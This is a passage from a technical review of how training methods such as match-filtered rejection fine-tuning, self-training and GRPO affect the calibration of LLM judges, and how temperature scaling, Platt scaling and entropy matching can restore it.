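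The training data explains most of the conflict. Four of the seven tasks were classification, such as sorting news articles by topic or answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. For these, Xie and colleagues used the original dataset labels without sampling or filtering. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label, much as one would measure a judge's confidence from the probability of its verdict token. The odds formula predicts no distortion in this baseline case, where the model trains on every label once. The average calibration error on these four tasks fell from 0.165 to 0.022.

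The other three tasks were school mathematics from GSM8K, TriviaQA questions with retrieved documents, and TriviaQA questions without them. In these tasks, the match filter did operate on the answers. For each mathematics problem, Xie and colleagues sampled solutions and kept the first one with the right final answer. For trivia questions, they sampled until an answer contained a reference answer.

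But they measured confidence separately from those answers, by asking the model whether its own answer was correct and reading the probability of "yes". The appendix states that the training data for this self-rating mixed correct and incorrect answers, so the model saw cases where the right verdict was "no", including on answers it had written itself. On these three tasks, the average calibration error fell from 0.161 to 0.049.

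A self-rating model is a kind of judge that grades a single answer with one of two verdicts. Xie and colleagues trained on the equivalent of labelled verdicts, not on sampled verdicts kept because they matched the label. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that training on labels without a filter improves calibration, but it does not test what happens when the verdicts pass through a match filter.

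They used self-generated answers for the sake of accuracy, not confidence. When they trained the model on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1% because those solutions did not suit the model's way of reasoning. When they trained it on its own correct solutions, accuracy rose to 94.6%. Developers of judges have a similar reason to sample critiques from the model they are training.

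### Rewarding only the right verdict

Xie and colleagues also trained the same model by reinforcement learning with GRPO. For self-rating, the reward was 1 for a correct "yes" or "no" and 0 otherwise. Developers use a similar method to train judges after training them on filtered data. The results on TriviaQA without documents match the theory well.

The table sorts the model's answers into tenths by confidence and shows the four middle groups. Each cell gives the average confidence that the answer is right, followed by the share of answers that were right.

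| Group | Before training | After supervised training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth tenth | 0.98 / 34% | 0.31 / 23% | 0.00 / 30% |
| Fifth tenth | 1.00 / 45% | 0.46 / 44% | 0.01 / 44% |
| Sixth tenth | 1.00 / 59% | 0.64 / 64% | 0.96 / 67% |
| Seventh tenth | 1.00 / 74% | 0.78 / 81% | 1.00 / 79% |

After supervised training, the model's confidence roughly tracked accuracy. After GRPO, the model gave almost no chance to answers that were right 44% of the time and near-certainty to answers that were right 67% of the time. Its confidence switches from low to high where answers are right about 50% of the time, as expected from a reward that favours always giving the likelier verdict.

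Its ranking on this task remained good, with AUROC rising from 0.829 to 0.869. Across all seven tasks, GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.809 and lowered the calibration error to 0.135. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower error to better accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and a confidence near 1.

They conclude that supervised training promotes calibration because it fits the frequencies in the data, whereas reinforcement learning maximizes reward. Rejection fine-tuning has features of both, because it applies the supervised loss to verdicts that earned a reward. It can therefore fit the wrong frequencies accurately.

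One round of rejection fine-tuning should distort calibration less than a long run of reinforcement learning. If the filter keeps all matches, the odds formula predicts that a calibrated confidence of 0.67 becomes 0.80 after one round. The GRPO model's 0.96 is closer to its prediction for several rounds.

Xie and colleagues also tested DPO, which had a calibration error of 0.117 and the lowest AUROC, 0.785. This result is weak evidence about judges like Con-J, which learn from pairs of written judgments, because the rejected answer in the DPO data for mathematics and trivia questions was an empty string. The model therefore never had to distinguish a good answer from a plausible bad one.

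### Five rounds of self-training without a filter

A model can also become overconfident without any label filter. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026), Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own answers, right or wrong. The trained model answered the same questions again, and the loop ran five times. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 600 held-out multiple-choice questions. They repeated the main experiments with three random seeds.

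The original model was right on 57.3% of the test questions, with an average confidence of 96.3%. A model this overconfident has little room to get worse, and almost any change that lowers its confidence looks like an improvement. Sumit and colleagues therefore first rescaled its confidence to be about right on average by dividing the log-probabilities of the options by a single number, called a temperature. They applied the same temperature to the model after the fifth round and measured the drift, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

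| | Original model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Drift | about 0 | +0.049 |
| Accuracy in the most confident fifth | 0.867 | 0.800 |

The model became about five points too confident, while its accuracy and overall ranking hardly changed. The ranking did get worse at the top, where mistakes among the 120 questions in the most confident fifth rose from 16 to an average of 24. Average precision, which gives more weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, and the drop was statistically significant in each of the three runs.

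This pattern matters for selective coverage because a judge that decides only its surest cases depends on the top of the ranking. The theory predicts that clear cases should be harder to rank for a sharper judge, because their confidences bunch together near 1. Sumit and colleagues used log-probabilities at full precision and found no ties, so rounding can't explain the extra mistakes. The order of the cases had changed, but relabelling by the odds formula assumes that it stays the same.

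### Why the model sharpened

Training on one's own answers need not change confidence at all. If a model samples from its own distribution and trains on those samples, the average push on its parameters is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\nabla \log p(y)\right] = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Training a model on its own random samples adds noise but doesn't push its probabilities consistently in one direction. In the ocean pair, suppose the model picks A with probability 0.7. Each sample of A raises the log-odds of A by 0.3 units, and each sample of B lowers them by 0.7, because a rarer outcome has a stronger effect. If ten samples contain seven of A and three of B, the changes cancel exactly.

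A match filter upsets this balance. Suppose 100 pairs look alike, 70 labelled A and 30 labelled B, and a calibrated model judges each one once. The filter keeps the verdicts that match the labels, 49 for A and 9 for B. The total push is 49 × 0.3 − 9 × 0.7, or +8.4 units towards A, so the filter alone moves the model towards overconfidence.

Sumit and colleagues had no such filter, so they looked for other departures from the ideal and found two. First, the model trained on each answer twice, and by the second pass the answer was no longer a fresh sample from the current model. Second, the sampler truncated the distribution at each step, keeping only the most likely tokens that together had 95% of the probability. When one token had 95% or more by itself, the sampler always chose it. This happened at 73% of steps in the first round and 90% after five rounds, so the truncation became stronger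 as the model sharpened.

They tracked sharpening by entropy, which measures how spread out the model's token probabilities are. A value of 1 in the second column means the entropy stayed the same from round to round.

| What the model trained on | Entropy kept per round | Drift | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers twice, truncated sampling | 0.795 | +0.049 | 3 |
| All answers twice, exact sampling | 0.856 | +0.026 | 1 |
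| Random half of the answers twice, truncated | 0.881 | −0.003 | 3 |
| Most confident half twice, truncated | 0.830 | +0.046 | 1 |
| All answers once, truncated | 0.944 | −0.017 | 3 |
| All answers once, exact sampling | 1.003 | −0.073 | 1 |

Training on each answer once removed most of the sharpening, and exact sampling removed the rest. As a control, training on a random half of the answers used the same number of steps as one pass over all of them. It sharpened the model more than the single pass did, so repetition has an effect beyond the amount of training.

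However, stable entropy did not guarantee stable calibration. The model trained with one pass and exact sampling kept its entropy on the trivia answers but became underconfident on the multiple-choice test. The zero-push argument applies only to the distribution the model trains on, so confidence on another kind of task can still change. Training a judge on sampled critiques could likewise change its stated confidence even if its votes stayed calibrated.

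Only the row for the most confident half uses a filter, which selects by the model's confidence and ignores the labels. Training on that half pushed the model towards overconfidence compared with training on a random half of the same size. A match filter also favours cases where the model is confident, if the model is usually right about them. Sumit and colleagues used one seed and one selection rule, and they present the result as a warning.

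Any pipeline that trains on filtered judgments may also involve repetition and truncation, so comparing a judge before and after such training would measure their effects together with the filter's. To isolate the filter's effect, an experiment would have to use the same sampler and the same number of passes for filtered and unfiltered judgments. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* lists among its limitations that it cannot show how its remedies interact with "a real improvement signal such as a correctness filter".

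### Recalibration without labels

Because most of the change was a general shift in confidence, Sumit and colleagues tried to undo it with a single temperature per round. Without using labels, they chose the temperature that returned the model's average entropy on the test questions to that of the calibrated original. They adapted this method, which they call entropy matching, from an earlier one.

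For the standard loop, the correction made no visible difference. The calibration error after five rounds was 0.090 with the old temperature, 0.090 with entropy matching, and 0.089 with a temperature fitted to labels. Some of that error is noise, because even a perfectly calibrated model scores well above zero on a test of only a few hundred questions. This makes a drift of five points hard to see.

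Larger drifts were easier to correct. When half of the training answers in each round were reference answers from the dataset, the model ended 19 points underconfident, and entropy matching cut its calibration error from 0.192 to 0.074. When a larger model, Qwen3-8B, was trained only on reference answers, entropy matching cut the error from 0.247 to 0.057. In all but one of the 1.7-billion-parameter comparisons, the error after entropy matching was within 0.010 of the error with a temperature fitted to labels.

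Rescaling did little to improve discrimination, which required a change in training. The focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently, raised AUROC from 0.704 with the standard loop to 0.742 but left the model 13 points underconfident. Entropy matching then reduced the model's calibration error from 0.147 to 0.094 and preserved the gain in discrimination. With three seeds, Sumit and colleagues could not rule out that the focal loss helped only by making the model learn less from its own answers.

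Entropy matching may work less well for a judge. It restores the model's uncertainty to its level before training, which was reasonable here because accuracy barely changed. But rejection fine-tuning usually makes a judge more accurate, so its confidence should rise too. Restoring its old entropy would then leave it underconfident.

### Overconfidence from repeated revision

A model's confidence can grow without further training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two models, Llama-2-7B and a Llama-8B version of DeepSeek-R1, to answer multiple-choice questions, then criticise and revise their answers over several rounds. They tested both short prompts and prompts for step-by-step reasoning, and measured confidence by token probabilities. They report that calibration error tended to rise over the rounds, with more mistakes among the high-confidence answers by the fifth.

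In most of these tests the models' parameters never changed, so the cause can't be the selection of training data. The models may have grown more committed to answers that were already in the prompt. A judge that revises its own verdict could have the same problem whether or not its training data was filtered.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on an existing dataset of self-corrections. Compared with basic prompting, this fine-tuning improved Llama-2's accuracy and calibration, but it gave the DeepSeek model the lowest accuracy of any method and one of the highest calibration errors. They suggest that the dataset did not suit a model that already reasoned well. Because they did not vary how the dataset was filtered, the comparison can't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of unfamiliar text.

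They then tested whether to recalibrate before the revisions, after them, or at every round. The paper's abstract favours recalibrating at every round, but its results and conclusion favour doing so once at the end. The second makes more sense, since each revision can shift confidence again after a correction. It also agrees with Sumit and colleagues' finding that a temperature fitted at the start goes out of date.

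### Filters on a judge's own training data

One experiment, in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), compares two filters on the same kind of training data for a judge. The judge is trained to check each step of a mathematical solution, writing out its reasoning as it goes. The strict filter kept a judgment if its verdicts on the steps matched the step labels, which left 65,000 judgments. The loose filter checked only whether the final verdict matched the correctness of the whole solution, which left 128,000.

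A 1.5-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on each set and used as a judge to guide beam search, which keeps the most promising partial solutions and extends them. The judge trained on the loosely filtered set did substantially worse, despite having almost twice as much data. This supports the concern that a correct final verdict is a weak test of a critique's quality.

Beam search works better when the judge ranks partial solutions well, so the result is indirect evidence about discrimination. It does not measure calibration, because a judge that added 0.2 to every score would guide the search in the same way. Both versions were also trained only on judgments that had passed a match filter, so comparing them does not show the filter's effect. Measuring the calibration of these two judges and a third trained on unfiltered judgments would come close to the missing experiment.

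*Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) examines the confidence of a judge trained by reinforcement learning to rate solutions. On answers to 2024 AIME mathematics contest problems, its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones by a much wider margin than the original model's ratings did, and they varied less. The paper describes this as better calibration, but a wide margin is closer to discrimination. A judge that gave a rating of 1 to every right answer and a few wrong ones would also have a wide margin, but would be overconfident about those wrong answers.

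Developers of large systems have published little to fill the gap. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, reviewed the judges behind DeepSeek-GRM, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 and found no information in the four reports on whether the judges' scores are calibrated. They measured the calibration of their own judge throughout a reinforcement learning run, but that judge outputs a probability directly and writes no critiques, so there are no sampled judgments to filter.

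## Measurements of existing judges

Several groups have measured the calibration of existing judges, both off-the-shelf models and models trained to judge. Many are overconfident on hard cases, some by 30 points or more, although several newer ones do much better. The gap between confidence and accuracy depends heavily on how researchers read the confidence and score the verdicts. The studies can't show how much of the gap comes from filtering, because the judges they compare differ in other ways or were never trained on match-filtered data.

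### Fourteen off-the-shelf judges

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and the much weaker Mistral-Nemo. Each of the benchmark's 350 pairs contains a correct answer and a subtly wrong answer to a question about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code. The study measured confidence in all three ways, using ten samples per pair for repeated sampling. The table gives the calibration error (ECE) of seven of the judges.

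| Judge | Accuracy | Stated number | Ten samples | Verdict token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.12 | 0.13 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The accuracy column is for the stated-confidence runs. For nine of the 14 judges, the error was larger with ten samples than with stated confidence. The last two columns are close because the prompt asks for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. Unless the model reasons before replying, it writes no critique before the verdict that could vary from sample to sample and make the two readings differ.

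Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was 20% on a choice between two answers, where random guessing would get 50%. Most likely, a judge had to pick the correct answer in both presentation orders to count as right, though Tian and colleagues don't say so. That rule would exaggerate overconfidence, because it lowers accuracy while the confidence still refers to a single verdict.

A rough bound shows how much this could matter. If a judge is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 89% for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o when they state a number. Now suppose that every pair a judge failed was one where its verdict changed with the order, so that it was right on half of those pairs in any single order. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on single verdicts would then be 88%, so the scoring rule could explain its whole gap between confidence and accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy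 would be 75%, leaving it 14 points overconfident, and Mistral-Nemo would be overconfident by 34 points. The weak judges are therefore overconfident under either rule, but there is much less evidence that the strongest ones are.

Tian and colleagues also propose an ensemble called LLM-as-a-Fuser. One more model, the fuser, takes the verdicts, confidences and explanations of several judges and produces a final decision with its own confidence score. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy was 86.3% and ECE was 0.064, compared with 80.0% and 0.108 for a plain majority vote. The fuser overruled the majority correctly on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12.

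Qwen3-235B was better calibrated as the fuser than on its own because its accuracy rose by nine points, while its average confidence, calculated as before, rose only from about 89% to 93%. The method's results also depend on the choice of fuser. DeepSeek-R1 did worse as a fuser than alone, with its ECE rising from 0.121 to 0.214, and GPT-4o gained no accuracy while its ECE rose to 0.441.

These models are now old, and some current judges are far better calibrated. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) pooled several benchmarks of answer pairs and found an ECE of 0.056 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.087 for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. GPT-5.6 had an ECE of 0.075 without reasoning and 0.038 with it. The paper also tested 14 decision models, which return a probability without writing any text. Their ECEs ranged from 0.019, for Jev 1.14, to 0.132. Opus was the most accurate of the four generative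 judges on JudgeBench but had the largest ECE, so higher accuracy still doesn't guarantee better calibration.

Good calibration on one kind of task doesn't guarantee it on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) had four judges predict which attempts at contest programming problems would be accepted. The ECE was 0.063 for the DeepSeek judge, 0.126 for the OpenAI judge, 0.265 for Claude, and 0.304 for Gemini. In one test condition, Claude used only 11 distinct confidence values and Gemini only 10, fewer than the other two judges.

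### How J1 was trained

Comparing a trained judge with the model it started from helps show how training affects confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for three judges from Meta's J1 family, based on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained J1 with reinforcement learning (GRPO) rather than rejection fine-tuning, using 22,000 synthetic answer pairs. The judge wrote its reasoning and a verdict, and received a reward of 1 if the verdict was right and 0 otherwise. They describe no earlier stage of training on filtered judgments, so the comparison tests the reward that should favour always giving the likelier verdict, not the match filter.

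With a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO gets no training signal from a pair on which all samples agree, which is also the kind of pair that a filter for mixed cases drops. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that all samples agreed in 78% of groups while its judge was training. Its developers kept those groups useful by also penalising the distance between the judge's scores and target scores. They call this penalty "calibration", but it concerns the scores and not the probability that a verdict is right.

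### The probe and the Kuiper measure

Radharapu and colleagues compared four measures of a judge's confidence. The first was the number the judge stated. The second and third used ten samples at a temperature of 0.7. The second was the share of samples that gave a particular answer, and the third was the share that agreed with the majority verdict. The fourth was a linear probe, a small model that predicts from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right.

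The probe computes a weighted sum of the last token's activations at a layer near the middle of the network, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. The weights are trained on 4,000 labelled verdicts to minimise the Brier score. The judge itself doesn't change, and the probe needs one judgment per case instead of ten.

Their main measure of calibration was the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. It sorts the *n* verdicts from lowest to highest confidence and keeps a running total of the differences between outcome and confidence. With *S* for the confidence and *R* for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the total after *k* verdicts is

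$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(R_j - S_j)\,S_j$$

The Kuiper statistic is the highest value of this total minus the lowest, where the total starts at zero. Runs of overconfident verdicts lower the total, and runs of underconfident ones raise it. The extra factor *S* gives more weight to high-confidence verdicts, which a user is likely to accept without checking.

For the ten toy verdicts with confidences of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the total is −0.012 after the first group, −0.044 after the second and −0.089 after the third. The Kuiper statistic is therefore 0.089, compared with an ECE of 0.11.

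### Prompted judges and J1 compared

The next table gives the ECE on the correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a large benchmark whose pairs each contain a right and a wrong answer. In each cell, the first number is for the prompted model and the second for the J1 judge trained from it.

| Confidence reading | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.174 → 0.213 | 0.131 → 0.074 | 0.108 → 0.105 |
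| Share of ten samples | 0.170 → 0.260 | 0.208 → 0.144 | 0.145 → 0.130 |
| Majority of ten samples | 0.154 → 0.261 | 0.202 → 0.128 | 0.137 → 0.109 |
| Linear probe | 0.075 → 0.069 | 0.025 → 0.018 | 0.028 → 0.039 |

Training made the smallest judge worse and the largest one better on every reading except the probe. The same split appeared with both sampling methods on the other three test sets (PPE's human preferences, JudgeBench and RewardBench).

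The small judge's results match the theory's prediction for a reward that counts only correct verdicts. On human preferences, its accuracy rose from 57.7% to 60.5%, while the ECE of its majority vote rose from 0.143 to 0.310. If the majority vote was about as accurate as the single verdicts, its average confidence must have risen from roughly 72% to 92%. The 70-billion-parameter model's average confidence was already about 88% before training and was 86% afterward, so its votes had little room to become more one-sided.

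The Qwen judge doesn't fit this account. On RewardBench, the ECE of its majority vote rose from 0.035 to 0.249, while its accuracy stayed at about 94%. A judge that accurate can be overconfident by at most six points, so most of the error must be underconfidence. Its votes seem to have become more divided on easy cases, whereas reinforcement learning should make them more unanimous. Radharapu and colleagues don't explain the increase.

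Some of the overconfidence in the Llama judges probably comes from position bias. Whitehouse and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter J1 judge changed its verdict on 36.8% of the PPE correctness pairs when the two answers were swapped. If ten samples in a fixed order all agree on such a pair, the judge looks certain but is right only half the time. This alone could account for 18 of the 26 points of overconfidence in the table. For the 70-billion-parameter judge, which flipped on 21.9% of pairs, it could account for 11 of 13 points. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model flipped on even more pairs (44.1%), but its lower ECE suggests that its samples agreed less.

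The measured change in calibration also depends on the metric. On JudgeBench, with confidence measured as the share of ten samples, J1 training raised the small judge's ECE by about a third, from 0.193 to 0.259, but nearly quadrupled its Kuiper statistic, from 0.077 to 0.282. The two metrics can differ because Kuiper gives more weight to high confidence and errors in opposite directions partly cancel in it.

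J1 training may have distorted the judges' confidence, but there is little sign that it damaged discrimination, or how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. The AUROC of stated confidence on JudgeBench rose from 0.47 to 0.54 for the small Llama judge and from 0.58 to 0.62 for the large one, and stayed at 0.69 for Qwen. Token probabilities became more informative for all three judges.

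The probe's calibration error is low partly because it learned from 4,000 labels, while the other readings had no correction from labels. A simple rescaling of the stated numbers might have narrowed the gap. For the prompted Llama 8B on JudgeBench, the probe had the lowest ECE of the four readings, 0.119, but its AUROC was only 0.52, so it was not much better than a constant guess at finding that judge's mistakes.

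The probe was also the worst calibrated of the four readings on RewardBench for every Llama judge and for the prompted Qwen. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probe's caution. It was trained on PPE, where the judges' accuracy was mostly between 50% and 80%, and RewardBench is easier. The judges' stated confidence looked well calibrated on RewardBench because a judge that always states high confidence is close to its actual accuracy on easy cases.

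### A calibrated reward on hard problems

The FuturixAI study shows the same problem in the other direction, with an evaluator applied to harder cases. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested an evaluator they built, a 26-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3.8-27B. It reads a mathematics problem and one answer, and outputs a probability that the final answer is correct. This probability is used directly as the reward for training a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B.

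Before it becomes a reward, the probability goes through two corrections. The evaluator answers the question twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in each order, and the two probabilities are averaged into *p*. The second correction adjusts the log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds of the reward} = a \cdot \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted *a* and *b* on 1,024 labelled answers that four other models had written to MATH problems. They got *a* = 1.04 and *b* = −0.56, so the correction does little more than multiply the odds by 0.57. They then kept both values fixed for the whole training run.

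The control used the same Qwen backbone, prompt, averaging and 1,024 labels, but its probability came from the backbone's next-token probabilities for the two options. Each evaluator provided the rewards for its own training run, and the answer key gave the true result for all 25,600 answers in each run.

| Evaluator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuturixAI's trained readout | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.956 |
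| Same backbone, token probabilities | 0.141 | 0.106 | 0.943 |

Both evaluators were underconfident here. FuturixAI's evaluator gave an average reward 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy, and the control gave one 9 to 13 points below. This counts against the claim that token probabilities always make judges overconfident.

Halving the calibration error didn't clearly produce a better student. The student's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with FuturixAI's reward and to 75.5% with the control's, and that 1.3-point gap is within the noise of one run each. Under GRPO, scoring every answer five points too low also has no effect on training.

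Calibration was worse on harder problems. In a second experiment, the small model trained only on the 1,758 problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The evaluator became overconfident on answers to these problems, with an average confidence of 0.28 when only 17% were right. Its ECE rose to 0.11, but it still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.89.

The likely cause is the typical accuracy built into the correction. Of the 1,024 labelled answers, 36% were right, or odds of 0.56 to 1, while the odds on the hard problems were 0.20 to 1. If the evidence in an answer means the same thing in both sets, the evaluator should have multiplied its odds on the hard problems by 0.20/0.56, or about 0.36. This would have lowered a reward of 0.50 to 0.27 and one of 0.90 to 0.77. The sample of countries at war produced the same intercept error.

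It would also explain the underconfidence in the first experiment. The small model could already solve 72% of MATH500 problems before training, so its answers there were probably right far more often than those in the labelled set, where 36% were right.

Any evaluator can have this problem if it can't detect how hard the new cases are. Its confidence depends on both the answer itself and how often similar answers were right in the past, and that past rate becomes outdated when the mix of cases changes. A judge trained on data without easy cases may be underconfident in ordinary use. A judge may be overconfident on hard questions if a match filter removed its most confident mistakes from the training data. The mix can also change during reinforcement learning, as the model in training improves or its developers give it harder problems.

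A change of subject can have a similar effect. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the correction from MATH to four other domains, it lowered the ECE of FuturixAI's evaluator in all four but raised the control's in each. On instruction-following tasks, the control's ECE rose from 0.199 to 0.300. Before the correction, even FuturixAI's evaluator was overconfident about code, where only 74% of the answers it rated above 0.9 were right.

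### What differs between finished judges

Calibration estimates for the same model can differ widely between studies. On JudgeBench, Tian and colleagues report an ECE of 0.474 for the stated confidence of Llama-3.3-70B. Radharapu and colleagues report 0.145 for what appears to be the same model, also from stated confidence. The difference of 0.329 is larger than any change from J1 training.

About 22 of those points come from accuracy, which was 42% in one study and 64% in the other. The rule about answer order probably explains that difference. The other 11 or so points come from confidence, which averaged about 89% in the first study and 79% in the second, assuming the model was overconfident throughout. One prompt asked for the verdict and a number before the explanation, while the other asked the judge to reason first. The studies also used 350 and 620 JudgeBench pairs, respectively.

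A before-and-after comparison of one model avoids most of these differences, but an overconfident model's ECE can fall because its accuracy rose, even if its confidence did not change. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that its training lowered a Qwen-2.5-32B judge's ECE on RewardBench from 0.267 to 0.052, while accuracy rose from 69.6% to 90.9%. The ECE fell by 21.5 points and accuracy rose by 21.3, so the judge's average confidence may have been about 96% both before and after. This inference is tentative because the ECE was computed on coarse tiers of scores and may not refer to the same decisions as the accuracy.

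Few calibration figures seem to have been published for judges known to have learned from filtered judgments, such as DeepSeek-GRM and the Self-Taught Evaluator. Even with more figures, comparing these two judges with each other or with J1 would not isolate the effect of filtering. The first two differ in base model, verdict format, which model wrote the training judgments, and whether reinforcement learning followed, and any of these could cause a difference in ECE.

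### A comparison that would isolate the filter

A controlled test would train three versions of one base model on judgments from a single pool, with the same number of examples and passes. The first version would train on judgments that pass the match filter, and the second on a random sample of all the judgments. The third would train on unfiltered judgments too, but with each case appearing as often as it does in the filtered set. Comparing the second and third versions would show the effect of changing the mix of cases, and comparing the first and third would show the effect of removing wrong verdicts.

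The filtered judge would probably be more accurate than the unfiltered versions, so higher confidence alone would not show that it is overconfident. To attribute overconfidence to the filter, a study would have to find that the filtered judge's confidence exceeds its accuracy by a wider margin than the unfiltered versions' does, on the same held-out cases and in both answer orders. The margin would also have to be wider within bands of similar difficulty, not just on average.

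Such a test could also refute the odds formula. The formula predicts that log-odds double when all of a calibrated model's matches are kept, and don't shift when one match is kept per mixed case. The test would best measure confidence by repeated sampling, since the probability of the verdict token after a critique should barely change. If all the versions were equally overconfident, the cause would be fine-tuning in general or the base model.

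The test would need far more cases than JudgeBench has. With 350 pairs, the margin of error on an accuracy of 80% is about four points, and it roughly doubles within each band if the pairs are divided into four bands of difficulty. The measurements would also have to come before any reinforcement learning, which can shift a judge's confidence by itself, as it did for the smallest J1 judge.

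## Tests of ways to restore calibration

A developer who finds that a judge is overconfident can correct its probabilities after training, change the mix of judgments it trains on, or change what the training rewards. Correcting the probabilities afterwards takes little compute and is fairly well tested, but it can't restore a ranking that training has damaged. Much less evidence supports changing the training data. No published experiment seems to have measured the calibration of a judge trained on match-filtered judgments before and after one of these repairs, so the evidence comes from other judges and from models that do other tasks.

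### Reversing the odds formula

A developer who knows the recipe can invert the odds formula without using any labels. If the recipe draws four samples per case, drops cases that are too easy and keeps all other matches, the formula predicts the probability the judge learns for each true probability.

| True probability | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge learns | 0.786 | 0.887 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.981 |

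If the judge votes for A in 95.6% of samples, its corrected confidence is 0.90. In odds, the correction divides 22 to 1 by a distortion factor of 2.44 to get 9 to 1. The factor changes with the true probability, so the developer has to read the table from bottom to top instead of dividing by a constant. If the recipe keeps all matches, the judge learns the square of the true odds, so the developer only has to take the square root. This turns 81 to 1 back into 9 to 1, or 0.988 into 0.90.

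A developer who forgot about the too-easy filter would use the wrong rule and take the square root of the odds. This would lower the odds from about 22 to about 4.7 and the probability from 0.956 to 0.82, making the judge underconfident.

The reversal also needs a precise estimate of the judge's vote share. If the true share is 0.956, ten samples will be unanimous 64% of the time. A unanimous vote gives infinite odds, which the formula can't reduce. Nobody seems to have tested the reversal on a trained judge.

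### Temperature and Platt scaling

A developer who has labelled cases can fit the correction to them without knowing the recipe. The two-number correction that Agnihotri and Kapoor applied to their evaluator's rewards is Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by *a* and adds *b*. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) traces it to work on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Temperature scaling fits only one number, *T*, and divides the log-odds by it, which is the same as Platt scaling with *b* set to zero and *a* equal to 1/*T* (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). With either method, the developer usually chooses the values that make the labelled outcomes most probable.

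Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 exactly reverses the effect of the match filter, because keeping all matches doubles the log-odds. With the too-easy filter added, no single temperature corrects every probability exactly, but 1.41 turns 0.956 into 0.90 and 0.786 into 0.716, less than two percentage points above the correct 0.70. The shift *b* is meant to correct errors that push all cases in the same direction, such as those caused by a change in how often answers are right.

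*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested temperature scaling on two off-the-shelf judges. The scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of their verdict-token probabilities from 0.129 to 0.083 for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.210 to 0.153 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

Platt scaling did even better when Agnihotri and Kapoor applied it to a 27-billion-parameter model that checked the steps of mathematical solutions. With 100 labelled solutions, the ECE of the model's token probabilities fell from 0.211 to 0.015. The AUROC stayed at 0.940 because the order of the cases didn't change. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found the same for temperature scaling of yes-or-no answers about cause and effect, which also left the wrong answers wrong.

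In another comparison, Agnihotri and Kapoor used 100 labels each to correct their trained evaluator and the token probabilities of the same backbone, on answers from the PPE benchmark. The corrected ECEs were almost identical, 0.058 and 0.059, but the AUROCs were 0.809 and 0.709. The trained evaluator would therefore be much more useful for deciding which verdicts to accept, a difference that can't be seen from ECE alone.

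The choice between temperature scaling, which fits one number, and Platt scaling, which also fits a shift, depends on the error. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), one code model had an ECE of 0.22 after temperature scaling and 0.04 after Platt scaling, so it needed the shift. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) favors temperature scaling because Platt scaling, although it often cut calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03, squeezed the scores into a narrow range near the base rate.

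That objection seems too strong. Platt scaling keeps the order of cases whenever *a* is positive, and *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found a positive *a* in all 22 combinations of model and task it tested. If the corrected scores bunch near the base rate, the original confidences probably contained little information.

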